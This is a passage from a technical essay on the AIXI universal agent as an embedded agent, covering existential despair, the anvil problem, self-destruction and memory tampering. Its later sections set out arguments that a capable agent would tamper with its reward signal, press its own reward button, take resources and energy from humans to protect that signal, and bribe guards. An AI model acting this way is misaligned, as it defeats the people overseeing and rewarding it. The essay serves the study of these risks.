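An approximation may not detect such a small difference. The usual 64-bit format for decimal numbers can't represent positive values below about $2^{-1074}$, so a robot that used it would treat the two actions as tied. Leike and Hutter consider programs that may revise their choice any number of times before settling. By default, no such program can reproduce AIXI's choices, partly because determining whether two actions tie is hard. A program can settle on an action whose value is within a chosen margin ε of the best, but here both actions are within that margin unless ε is smaller than $10\cdot 2^{-10{,}000}$, so such an agent might turn right. Removing the action-ignoring programs first would solve this, but no general procedure can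 identify all the programs that ignore their input.

### Short clauses that decide everything

Christiano responds that many programs lie between these two in length. In his deliberately silly example, a program ignores the actions unless the agent outputs a particular string of 19 binary digits, in which case the next percept contains a large reward. Suppose this exception takes 50 bits, 19 for the digits and 31 for the test and the reward. Sending the digits to the motors would make the robot zigzag into a wall and miss its charger.

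| Program | Relative weight | Reward for driving to the charger | Reward for sending the digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-ignoring | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Action-ignoring with the clause | $2^{-50}$ | 10 | 110 |
| Override | $2^{-10{,}000}$ | 10 | 0 |

The first row doesn't affect the choice. The second favours the digits by $100\cdot 2^{-50}$, and the third favours the charger by $10\cdot 2^{-10{,}000}$. The advantage for the digits is larger by a factor of about $2^{9{,}953}$.

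When no reward arrives, the program with the clause drops out of the posterior, and AIXI can try a program with a different string. A sequence of 524,306 digits can contain every 19-digit string, so a robot that sends ten commands per second could test them all in under 15 hours. It would then try longer strings. A clause with a 9,000-digit string still takes fewer bits than the override, and no robot could test every string of that length. Christiano doesn't expect AIXI to follow exactly this routine, since many other clauses would also influence its behaviour, and he expects the result to be arbitrary.

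One commenter thought such programs would cancel out, because every clause that adds reward after a string has an equally short counterpart that subtracts the same amount. Christiano compares this to hoping that all the strange possibilities in Pascal's wager balance, and he considers it extremely unlikely. For the robot's ordinary motives to determine its actions, the clauses would have to cancel to within about one part in $2^{9{,}950}$. If the penalty clause were one bit longer than the bonus clause, half the effect would remain.

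Limits on reward also upset the balance between bonuses and penalties. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the robot normally receives 0.9, a bonus can add only 0.1 while a penalty can take away 0.9. AIXI would then mostly avoid the strings and leave the penalties untested, as it does under a dogmatic prior, but without a badly chosen machine. In the example with levers, a punishing clause of 20 bits was too long to matter. It can matter here because it can attach to the action-ignoring program, which is thousands of bits shorter than the override program that represents the ordinary environment.

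### What the override costs

The reply would succeed if the override took few bits to specify. If it took 20 bits and the shortest strange clause took 50, the override program would have $2^{30}$ times the weight of the program with the clause. The clause would then change a decision only if the reward it specified were about a billion times the ordinary reward.

Christiano's figure of 10,000 bits is probably too high for the robot. The action-ignoring program already contains code that finds and follows the camera's cable, and the motor cable leaves the same computer. In reply to a commenter, Christiano agreed that finding the second cable would take substantially fewer bits once the program had found the first, but he thought it would still take enough for his argument to hold. If it took 300 bits, the program with the 50-bit clause would still have $2^{250}$ times the weight of the override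 program.

Wyeth's other objection is more promising. Under AIXI's prior, a program has to encode the percepts it prints, but it receives the actions as input, so an override program needs no extra bits to specify the robot's actions. Another commenter imagines that the agent's input begins with a copy of its own output. A program that copies the action is then very short, while a program that ignores the action has to compute what the agent did some other way.

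This helps only when the action-ignoring program can't compute the actions. In Christiano's set-up it can, because the agent is deterministic. Everything in its output comes from its own code and its earlier input, both of which the simulation already contains. A robot's designers could change this by adding noise. Suppose a device reverses one motor command in a thousand at random, and AIXI records the command that the motors received. The device must use physical chance, since a simulation could compute the output of a formula. The camera shows which way the robot went, so the action-ignoring program has to read the reversals from the tape. This takes an average of 0.0114 bits per command, while the override program reads them from its input. The two have equal weight after

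$$n=\frac{10{,}000}{0.0114}\approx 877{,}000$$

commands, or about a day at ten commands per second. If the override takes only 300 bits, 44 minutes are enough. Every strange clause attached to the action-ignoring program loses weight at the same rate, so ordinary motives soon decide the robot's choices again.

### Can a program predict AIXI?

AIXI is uncomputable, so no program can simulate a computer that runs it exactly. A program can still reproduce any finite list of AIXI's actions by storing them. It can also predict all of AIXI's actions if AIXI settles into a simple pattern, such as always pulling the left lever.

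If no program can generate the whole sequence of actions, and the actions show up in the percepts, the number of bits needed by a program that ignores the actions grows without limit. The override program then eventually gets more weight, although this could take arbitrarily long. For the exact agent, the override program is also closer to the truth, because the agent's commands come from outside the computable physics.

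For a computable approximation, the action-ignoring program is the true one, but the approximation can't run it in full because it would have to simulate itself simulating the world, and so on without end. One commenter concluded that no computable approximation would ever consider a world containing a model of itself. Christiano replied that he can't simulate himself either, yet he can learn that human behaviour follows from physical laws and use that to make predictions.

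He does think an approximation might avoid despair because it can't check most of what physics predicts. The approximation can easily check that the override program gives the right signal on the outgoing wire, because that signal is its own output, but it has time to check only a few of the signals that physics predicts there. If it is 99% confident in each unchecked signal and treats the possible errors as independent, the action-ignoring hypothesis loses 0.0145 bits per unchecked signal, and its 10,000-bit advantage disappears after about 690,000 of them.

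Christiano doesn't expect this to last. A sensible reasoner should give some fixed probability to the claim that physics predicts every signal correctly. If that probability is one in a million, the action-ignoring hypothesis loses only 20 bits in total. The agent might also observe its own hardware. Once it can see the voltage in the chip that causes the signal on the wire, ordinary physics predicts the signal as well as the override does. Its software might even use the fact that an algorithm produces its outputs, which would give it a direct reason to treat the two hypotheses as equivalent.

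A commenter on *AIXI and Existential Despair* describes another way for a program to use the action. The program contains the world and the agent, and returns what would follow if the agent's algorithm produced that action. Changing the action would then also change what any copies of the agent do. The commenter thinks a suitable training record could make AIXI act on such programs, but doesn't claim that this would happen by itself.

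### Joint AIXI

An agent could instead predict its own actions along with its percepts. *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of posts, argues that researchers should state AIXI's supposed failures as an embedded agent precisely within its own theory, and expects that they can repair many of them. Wyeth and Hutter do this for the most direct modification, joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts. If h is the history so far, the probability of percept e after action a is

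$$\frac{\xi(h\,a\,e)}{\xi(h\,a)}.$$

Joint AIXI then plans with these probabilities as AIXI does with its own. Its programs have no action input, so none of them needs an override. A physics-with-location program reads the robot's motor commands and camera images from the simulated world and prints both.

The formula treats an action as evidence about which program is true. Suppose two programs have equal weight. In the first, the robot comes from a factory whose robots turn left 90% of the time and have good batteries, which bring a reward of 1. In the second, it comes from a factory whose robots turn left 10% of the time and have bad batteries, which bring a reward of 0. The turn has no effect on the battery. AIXI expects a reward of 1/2 from either turn. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 from turning left and 0.1 from turning right, so joint AIXI turns left. It is following evidential decision theory,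 which recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a high reward. AIXI follows causal decision theory, which counts only the action's effects.

Wyeth and Hutter can't use the standard convergence theorem for joint AIXI, because it assumes that the data come from a source in the prior, and joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any source in the prior. They know too little about which actions the agent will take, so they study the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

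In that case, joint AIXI can fail to learn even a very simple environment, in which the action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. AIXI's own mixture learns this environment with a small total loss, whatever the actions. But for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole series of correct rewards falls to zero. This would happen, for example, if it kept giving the correct reward a probability of 0.9, since the product after 100 steps is about 0.00003. Wyeth and Hutter adapt this result from a 2011 theorem about sequences in which every second bit copies the one before it.

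Their positive result is for a normalised version, which divides each probability by the total for all possible next symbols. In any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, the probability this version assigns to the correct percept approaches 1, even if an adversary chooses the actions. In the failing example, the missing probability must therefore go to programs that stop printing, since normalising wouldn't help if it went to the wrong reward. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments with chance, but that question is open, as is whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that make it fail.

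They also describe a mixture that takes its predictions from the same joint programs but changes their weights only in response to percepts. It dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's. In the factory example, turning left would no longer count as evidence for good batteries.

### Universal agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a prior over "universes", hypotheses that include the agent and give probabilities for its actions as well as its percepts. An ordinary Solomonoff prior over universes leaves out the true one, because a universe that contains an agent planning with this prior is harder to compute than any universe the prior covers. Adding the true universe to the prior would change the agent's behaviour, so the new prior would leave out the universe containing the changed agent.

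The paper resolves this circularity with an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer. Given a number p, the oracle reports whether the agent's predictor assigns a certain next bit a probability above p. The predictor averages over programs that may consult the same oracle, so the oracle's answers depend on what those programs output, which can in turn depend on its answers. The paper proves that a consistent set of answers exists, provided that the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. It calls the resulting predictor a reflective universal inductor.

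An older device, the reflective oracle, instead answers questions about individual programs, and it has to answer some of them at random. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be false. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and there is no contradiction.

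A program that uses the new oracle may ask it only a limited number of questions per output bit, so an agent can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles allow unlimited planning, but they arbitrarily assign the probability that a program never finishes to output 0 or output 1.

The agent can partly make up for its limited planning by predicting its own later behaviour. When it compares the actions available now, it assumes that it will afterwards act as it predicts. Once it has learned to predict choices that already look one step ahead, planning one more step amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on. The proof that this process approaches unlimited planning assumes that the agent's forecasts of its own behaviour don't become much worse after an unusual action. The paper also shows that Solomonoff-type mixtures violate this assumption, and offers the alternative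 of letting the number of planned steps grow over time.

The main theorem is that if the agent's prior dominates the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth, including its predictions of its own actions and of other agents like it. Groups of such agents approach a state in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs agree with what it observes.

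Because actions count as evidence, these agents can cooperate where AIXI wouldn't. Suppose two robots with the same software each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each receives 2, and if neither does, each receives 1. If only one cooperates, it receives 0 and the other receives 3. AIXI treats the other robot's choice as independent of its own choice in that round, so it always expects 1 more from refusing. If a self-predicting agent gives a probability q to the other robot making the same choice, it expects

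$$\text{cooperate: }2q,\qquad \text{refuse: }q+3(1-q)=3-2q,$$

so it cooperates when q is above 3/4. The authors prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always contains some link of this kind between the agent and its surroundings, because a program can describe two similar agents more briefly than two unrelated ones. If we removed the link by choosing the agent's policy and its environment independently, an agent that plans in full would behave like an ordinary one that doesn't predict itself.

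The convergence theorem covers only the actions that the agent takes. For untried actions, the paper assumes that the prior gives every possible history a positive probability. This is easy to arrange by including a universe of pure coin tosses, in which every history is possible. The agent's predictions about untried actions are then well defined but not necessarily sensible.

Suppose the physics program assigns probability 1 to the robot turning left. To evaluate a right turn, a self-predicting agent must exclude that program and use the others. One of them simulates the same left turn but misprints the command as "right", which adds perhaps 35 bits to its length. In another, a stray particle reverses the command on its way to the motors, with a probability of perhaps $2^{-50}$. The misprint has $2^{15}$, or about 33,000, times the weight of the reversal, so the agent expects to see the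 left corridor whichever way it turns. Existential despair can therefore occur even when no program has an action input to ignore.

Random reversals help here as well. If the robot's controller reverses about one command in a thousand (roughly $2^{10}$), a real right turn has about $2^{25}$ times the weight of the misprint, and the agent expects to see the corridor on the right. But the reversals would also send the robot over the edge of a staircase about once in every thousand times it decided to turn away.

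## A robot that can destroy its own computer

A fall down the stairs might wreck the robot's wheels but leave its computer running. If the computer sits in a case on the robot's back, though, and the robot's arm can lift an anvil above it, AIXI may drop the anvil on its own computer to see what happens. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the anvil problem. Such a robot would need either an impossible computer to run AIXI or a very good approximation to AIXI.

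### What the programs predict after the blow

As Wyeth and Hutter put it, nothing that happens in the environment overwrites AIXI's policy. An environment program can print black images forever, ignore all later actions, or stop printing, but it can't remove the maximization over later actions from AIXI's action rule. AIXI therefore evaluates a blow to its own computer as if it would still choose the best actions afterwards.

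A program also can't describe AIXI's destruction by simulating AIXI and then breaking the simulation, because AIXI is uncomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that, for the same reason, the standard theory doesn't cover a world that contains other agents like AIXI. If the robot watches an anvil crush its twin, AIXI can learn what the wreck looks like, but no program can represent the twin exactly.

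A physics-with-location program's predictions after the blow depend on where it inserts the actions. The override program considered earlier is a cable override, which inserts them at the motor cable. If the anvil crushes only the computer, the cable survives, and the program predicts that the wheels will keep responding to AIXI's actions. A register override inserts the actions inside the computer, at the register that holds the next command. The simulated circuits must then carry the signal to the motors, which they can't do once crushed, so this program predicts a motionless robot and a fixed view. The two programs give the same percepts until something disrupts the signal between the register and the cable.

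If the anvil also crushes the camera, the read-out rule has no signal to follow. It might print zeros, sample the voltage of the debris, or search for the camera's cable forever and print nothing. Bensinger suggests stranger predictions in *The Problem with AIXI*, his dialogue with a fictional defender of AIXI called Xia. If dirt has often blurred the lens, AIXI might expect to see better without the camera. It might also expect to lift heavier objects once its clumsy body is gone.

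### Death as missing probability

Programs that stop printing are the reason Solomonoff's prior is only a semimeasure. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. After history h and action a, environment ν gives death the probability

$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid h\,a).$$

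If no percept arrives, no further action can follow, because a policy chooses actions only for histories that end in a percept.

The expected reward is a sum in which each reward is multiplied by the probability of the percept that contains it. A percept that never arrives adds nothing to the sum. Stopping therefore has the same value as entering a state where the reward is 0 forever, and Martin and colleagues prove this for every policy.

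Subtracting the same amount from all rewards usually leaves an agent's choices unchanged, because it lowers every plan's total equally. Here it can reverse them, because death still counts as 0. Suppose the robot has ten steps left and knows it will earn 0.7 per step if it leaves the anvil alone, while dropping the anvil ends the percepts immediately.

| Plan | Total with rewards in [0, 1] | Total after subtracting 1 from each reward |
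|---|---|---|
| Leave the anvil alone | 7 | −3 |
| Drop it, and percepts stop | 0 | 0 |
| Drop it, and percepts continue with the lowest reward | 0 | −10 |

With the original rewards, the robot leaves the anvil alone. With rewards in [−1, 0], it drops the anvil if doing so stops its percepts, because 0 is better than −3. The last row shows that it would still leave the anvil alone if the penalty for destruction shifted along with the other rewards.

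Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are non-negative, the agent avoids any action that means certain immediate death, as long as some other action has a value above zero. If rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, but they acknowledge that an agent trying to destroy itself would be a safety risk.

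Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether missing probability means death. They propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and evaluating each plan by the worst continuation. With rewards in [0, 1], the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so nothing changes. With rewards in [−1, 0], the worst continuation is a reward of −1 forever, as in the last row of the table, and the robot leaves the anvil alone.

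The two interpretations can disagree even when all rewards are positive. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the environment stops before giving it. A reward at step t is multiplied by $2^{-t}$. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3 if stopping gives no reward. If the percepts must continue and the lowest possible reward is 1, always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3, which makes it the better policy. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability usually coincides with a chance of death. They also concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

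Unlike the agent in the table, AIXI doesn't know its environment. Suppose programs with a share d of the weight stop after the blow, and the rest predict that a lighter robot will earn 0.8 per step. With the original rewards, dropping the anvil is worth 8(1 − d) over ten steps, compared with 7 for leaving it alone, so AIXI drops it if d is below 1/8.

Surviving a danger makes AIXI underestimate it. Suppose the robot works under a loose shelf that has a 10% chance of crushing it at each step. One program models this risk correctly. Another predicts the same percepts but rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, leaving no chance of death. Each step the robot survives multiplies the second program's relative weight by 1/0.9, which amounts to a factor of 194 after 50 steps. Only the robot's death could have favoured the first program. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance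 of death, for the actions it actually takes, approaches zero however dangerous those actions are. AIXI can still expect other actions to kill it. For example, a robot that has always kept away from a cliff may go on believing that a fall would be fatal.

### Why AIXI can't learn from the blow

Rob B mainly argues that a fatal blow prevents the percepts that would eliminate the mistaken programs. AIXI therefore has to know about the danger beforehand, and Rob B argues that its prior doesn't supply that knowledge. A program that reproduces the past record and then halts needs an instruction to halt, which nothing in the record supports, so it is longer than a program without one. Rob B compares AIXI to someone whose toaster has burned them all morning, who has no reason to expect that the universe will end when they next make toast. Xia suggests adding a special DEATH symbol that repeats forever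 once it appears, but a program that prints the new symbol also needs extra code.

This argument works against programs that need a separate instruction to halt, but not against a physics program that stops because its read-out rule can no longer find the camera's cable. The same code then produces both the past images and the silence, so the silence takes no extra bits. But the program stops only if the blow destroys whatever it reads. If the camera survives, the program keeps printing images.

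An AIXI specialist who commented anonymously on Bensinger's posts thought it hardly matters whether the percepts end. Expecting a black image and the worst possible reward forever would deter AIXI just as well, and a program can easily output both. The specialist added that any learner, including a human, may fail to recognise a danger it has never met. The first point is a good answer to the claim that AIXI can't represent death, but AIXI still needs data that make low rewards probable after its computer is destroyed.

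### Training with pain and warnings

A teacher could supply such data by lowering the reward whenever the robot lifts something heavy above its case. AIXI would only have to predict that lifting the anvil brings less reward, which doesn't require understanding death. Rob B replies that small penalties may not be enough. Suppose the robot has 1,000 steps left at a reward of 0.7 per step, and programs with a share u of the weight predict a reward of 1 per step after the anvil hits the case. The rest predict no change. AIXI then expects to gain 300u by dropping the anvil, so a penalty of 5 units deters it only if u is below 1/60. A penalty of 300 units would always be enough, but the teacher would have to make AIXI expect it without ever letting the anvil fall.

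AIXI may also learn that the penalties come from the teacher and stop when the teacher leaves the room. The teacher can warn only about dangers that people recognise. Training by warnings therefore relies on the teacher knowing what is deadly, the danger building up slowly enough for a warning, and AIXI expecting the penalties to continue without supervision.

Wyeth suggests connecting pain sensors in the robot's body directly to its reward. The robot would then receive penalties even when nobody was watching, and AIXI wouldn't need a definition of its body. This assumes that the designers put sensors where the dangers are and that harmful events trigger them before destroying the robot. One commenter on Wyeth's argument pointed out that people who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly. Humans may therefore also depend on pain more than on a correct theory of what they are.

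As a more permanent deterrent, Xia proposes putting AIXI in a simulated hell before giving it a body, so that it expects to return there if the body is destroyed. Rob B doubts that such a large false belief would affect only the decisions AIXI's designers intended. If AIXI tested the belief safely, it might also discover that it was false.

### Generalising from damage

AIXI might instead infer the danger from smaller accidents. If a broken wheel reduces the robot's reward and a broken arm reduces it further, a short program may predict that a crushed computer will reduce it to zero. Xia compares this to predicting that the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will continue with 2 and then zeros. Rob B answers that a real record of rewards is much less regular, and that every previous run of low rewards has eventually ended. The inference works only if the data include many degrees of damage, reward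 falls as damage increases, and the same pattern extends to the computer.

A reader of the dialogue proposed a more informative experiment with several computable versions of AIXI, each connected to the others so that it can read their percepts and rewards. After an anvil falls on one machine, the survivors read useless signals from its connection. A program that uses the same rule to read percepts from every machine is probably shorter than one with a special rule for the machine making the prediction. The shorter program would predict that a blow to the predicting machine would have the same result. Watching a twin's destruction through a camera gives much weaker evidence, because the images don't show what happens to the twin's percepts.

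### Wyeth's experiments on the hardware

Wyeth argues that AIXI could learn to protect its computer if engineers first interfered with the computer in harmless ways. Suppose AIXI chooses "left", but an electrode changes the command to "right", and the history records "right". Ordinary AIXI treats "right" as an action someone else chose on its behalf, and sees no sign that its hardware was involved. Wyeth's modified AIXI ignores the recorded actions and recalculates from its percepts what it would have chosen at each step, so it finds that it chose "left" and saw the robot turn right.

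The cable override can't easily explain this mismatch. If the engineers alter 100 commands and each exception takes 10 bits to specify, the cable override needs 1,000 extra bits. It could use a rule about electrodes instead, but that rule wouldn't cover anvils. If the engineers also use heat, magnets and loose wires, the cable override needs more rules, while the register override predicts all the effects from the simulated circuits. Once the register override has most of the weight, AIXI expects to lose control of the robot when the computer breaks. It then leaves the anvil alone if it expects more reward from a robot it controls than from a motionless one.

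Wyeth proves that if a program can compute how the interference changes the commands, the modified agent receives percepts with the same probabilities as ordinary AIXI would in an environment with the interference built in. The application to the anvil is an informal argument. It assumes that before the robot has a strong arm, engineers can tamper with its computer in varied ways without destroying it, and that the robot can see its own movements. The modification also discards the record that made random reversals useful against programs that ignore actions, so it can't be directly combined with random reversals.

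Upgrades may be harder to learn about than damage. A real machine would only approximate AIXI's choices, and with more computing power it would recalculate what it should have done earlier. It might then treat its past mistakes as interference and conclude that more computing power reduces interference. Wyeth hasn't been able to prove that it would reach this conclusion.

### Tampering with memory

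Recalculating past choices works only if the stored percepts are genuine. If an intervention also erases AIXI's memory of it, AIXI can't learn from a later penalty what to avoid. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) studies agents whose memory the environment can rewrite.

An agent can sometimes detect a false memory by checking whether it would have taken the recorded actions. An environment can evade this check by deleting part of the record. For example, it might let the agent act for 100 steps, erase the last 50, change the last remaining observation, and repeat. The agent would have taken every action it remembers, even though half of its history keeps being erased.

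A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but it would not reveal a complete forged history of the right length. Once a reward-seeking agent such as AIXI has stopped exploring, a program can predict its actions, so the environment can forge histories with the right actions any number of times. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that an agent that acts only to gain knowledge could be fooled only a finite number of times, because its actions never become predictable in this way.

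Acting at random can be provably better than following any fixed rule. Suppose an agent has two actions, and the environment gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's action differs from the one it took on its second step. After every unsuccessful step, the environment resets the agent's memory to the same state. A deterministic agent always responds to that state with the same action, so it gets no reward. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin gets an average reward of 1/2 per step.

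An agent that knows its memory may be false also needs a probability for being in its present memory state. Orseau and Ring add up the weights of the environments that could produce that state, over all possible times and sequences of actions. Suppose the memory is 100 ones. An environment that copies the agent's actions into memory produces this state for only one of the $2^{100}$ possible action sequences, while an environment that always writes ones produces it for all of them. If their programs have equal weight, the second environment is $2^{100}$ times more probable. The sum must give later times less weight because it covers infinitely many of them, and Orseau and Ring suspect that no way of weighting the times is uniquely correct.

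### Space-time embedded agents

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), go further and make the whole agent part of the environment. In an intermediate version, the environment can rewrite the agent's code and memory, but an outside computer of unlimited power still runs the code. In the full version, the environment runs it too. Let $\pi_1$ be the agent's initial program and $\pi_t$ the contents of its part of the world at step t. The best initial program of at most l bits is

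$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^l}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

Here ρ gives the probabilities of what the world does next, u measures how good the history is, and $\gamma_t$ is the discount. This formula has a single maximum, over initial programs, whereas AIXI's has one at every step. Once the initial program is chosen, the world determines everything. If an anvil crushes the computer, $\pi_t$ describes debris from then on, and the formula evaluates what the debris does.

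Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a pattern of cells in the Game of Life. The pattern includes a "heart", and each step that the heart survives is worth 1. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best initial pattern may need to detect and avoid them. A destroyed heart ceases to exist, so the definition needs no special symbol or missing probability to represent death. The definition also includes limits on memory and computing time, and actions that improve the agent's hardware can have value under it.

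However, once the environment contains the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that gives reward 0 forever to an agent with that code and reward 1 to all others. There is also no longer a separate exchange of actions and percepts, which makes it harder to reason about what the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the full version is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the framework elegant but proposes a different agent, which models itself and whose definition specifies how to compute its values.

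The definition also leaves the hardest part of the anvil problem, choosing ρ, to the designers. Orseau and Ring acknowledge how little anyone knows about the right choice for our universe. If ρ wrongly predicts that the robot will work better after the blow, the formula can select a program that drops the anvil.

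## What AIXI believes its reward measures

Orseau and Ring's formula contains a function u that measures how good a history is, and the designers have to write that function. AIXI doesn't need such a function, because every percept includes a reward. But AIXI has to predict its future rewards, and two programs can compute the same past rewards from different parts of the simulated world.

Suppose the robot tidies desks. After each attempt, a person checks the desk and presses a button if the desk is tidy. The button sends a pulse along a wire to the robot's computer, which records a reward of 1. An event program simulates the office and prints 1 whenever the desk is tidy. A signal program simulates the same office and prints 1 whenever the pulse arrives. As long as the person judges correctly and the wire works, both programs reproduce the recorded rewards. But if the robot left a desk messy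 and pressed the button itself, the event program would predict a reward of 0 and the signal program would predict 1.

### Which read-out rule is shorter

*From AGI to ASI* points out that AIXI's prior favours simple reward functions as well as simple environments. In a program that simulates fundamental physics, the reward signal is probably easier to specify than the event it is meant to track. The program already follows the camera's cable into the robot's computer, where the reward wire also ends, so finding the wire might take another 300 bits. Defining a tidy desk in terms of particles and fields might take 5,000. The signal program would then have $2^{4{,}700}$ times the weight of the event program.

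In a game-like hybrid, the event program can be shorter than the signal program, because the hybrid already contains desks and papers as objects but has no wires. "No papers on the desk" might take 50 bits there, while a button, a wire and a pulse might take 500, which gives the event program a 450-bit lead. If the person wrongly presses or wrongly fails to press the button at one desk in a hundred, and the camera shows the button, the signal program can compute the reward from whether the button is pressed. The event program has to encode each exception, which takes an average of 0.081 bits per desk, so its lead disappears after about 5,600 desks.

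### The experiment with the piece of paper

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable learner will test which kind of hypothesis is right and then take control of the reward signal. Cohen, who also doubted that the inhabitants of a simple universe could steer a predictor, explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

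He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, which removes the problem of human error. A camera films the box, software reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Every past reward has equalled both the number on the box and the number in the camera's image. The agent can test which of the two determines its reward by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes every hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box.

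For the robot, the equivalent test is to press the button once without tidying. Suppose it has 1,000 desks left and earns an average of 0.7 per desk by honest work. Let s be the signal program's share of the posterior, with the event program holding the rest. If the signal program is right, the robot can earn 1 per desk from the test onwards. If the event program is right, the robot loses one desk's reward and goes back to tidying. The expected totals are

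$$\text{test: }1000\,s+699.3\,(1-s),\qquad \text{never test: }700 .$$

Testing is better whenever s is above about 0.23%, so AIXI would skip the test only if the event program were at least about nine bits shorter than the signal program. If the two programs are equally likely, the test raises the expected total from 700 to about 850. It would then be worthwhile even with a 17% risk that somebody noticed and switched the robot off for good.

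The test matters when the two programs have similar lengths. If the signal program is 4,700 bits shorter, AIXI is already almost certain that the button determines its reward, so it presses the button because it expects the reward, without needing to experiment first.

Once only signal programs remain, AIXI values a tidy desk only if it leads to a pulse. An agent that plans far ahead also has a reason to protect the signal. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter say that asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans could damage the camera, and argue that more energy can always reduce the risk further. In Cohen's example, an agent that can raise its chance of a million years of maximal reward from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$ will do so, because its goal doesn't count the energy used as a loss. He and Hutter conclude that such an agent would leave no energy for people to live on. This follows for AIXI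 with a long horizon if some plan would give it that much control, but nobody can check in advance whether such a plan exists.

### Six assumptions and their critics

Cohen presents the argument as depending on six assumptions, and most of the objections to it deny one of them.

| Assumption | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | Training that selects good behaviour without any representation of reward |
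| It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises the value of information | Pessimistic planning |
| It has no overwhelming prior bias towards the event | A narrow task such as chess |
| Testing costs little | A very short horizon |
| Its actions are varied enough to make lasting control of the reward possible | A sealed room |
| It can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win | Equally capable guards |

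AIXI meets the first two by definition, which matters for an objection from Alex Turner that trained agents don't aim for reward. He argues that training selects agents whose behaviour earned reward, and that these agents need not represent reward at all. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people try to maximise it. Cohen replies that an agent moving through a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and can then interfere with that observation. He adds that evolution is slow and can't train on imagined cases, such as a world with sperm banks, whereas a learning algorithm with a model of the world can. Whether or not Turner is right about trained agents, his objection doesn't apply to AIXI, because its action rule explicitly adds up rewards.

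Cohen has also worked on a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by its worst outcome among the hypotheses the agent finds plausible. In the desk example, the worst result is 699.3 for testing and 700 for honest work, so the agent never touches the button. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act for it. By copying the mentor's actions that turned out well, it should eventually earn at least as much as the mentor.

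Cohen treats chess as an exception. If an agent's percepts contain only chess positions and results, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis that includes a planet, a computer and a program that checks the board. The event hypothesis is then a local model, and the agent would spend no time testing it. AIXI is therefore less likely to tamper when a local model has most of the weight. By contrast, rich video that favours physics-with-location programs also makes the computer and its wires easy to describe.

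One interviewer suggests training the agent with false signals that people mark as not counting. Cohen thinks a signal hypothesis could account for this by adding a short exception, so that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "doesn't count" button. He would like researchers to find out whether repeated complications of this kind could eventually make the signal hypothesis long enough for the agent to dismiss it.

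The shorter the horizon, the higher s must be before the robot will test. With five desks left, it tests only if s is above 32%, and with one desk left, only if s is above 70%. A short horizon doesn't stop an agent that is already sure about the signal, but it limits how much the agent can do to protect the signal. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to increase its reward over the next hour. But if the agent could break the clock that ends the hour, the relevant time would be how long it takes to break the clock.

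He has also proposed sealing the agent in a room with the person who gives the rewards, letting it output only text, and counting only the rewards it receives before the door opens. The agent might still manipulate the person into rewarding false answers, but it would have no reason to influence anything that happens after the person leaves. The proposal works only if the agent cannot affect the outside world before the door opens.

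Guards would have to be as capable as the agent they watch. Cohen expects that if the guards also maximise reward, the agent will offer them a secure supply of it, and he sees no reason for them to refuse. He considers guards whose reward rises when the agent's falls, but thinks such a contest would be unstable because a small advantage for either side could decide it.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau ask which universal agents would falsify their own inputs if they could. In their model, each observation from the world passes through a delusion box before it reaches the agent. As part of every action, the agent sends the box a short program that can change the observation in any way. They compare four agents that plan as AIXI does but value different things.

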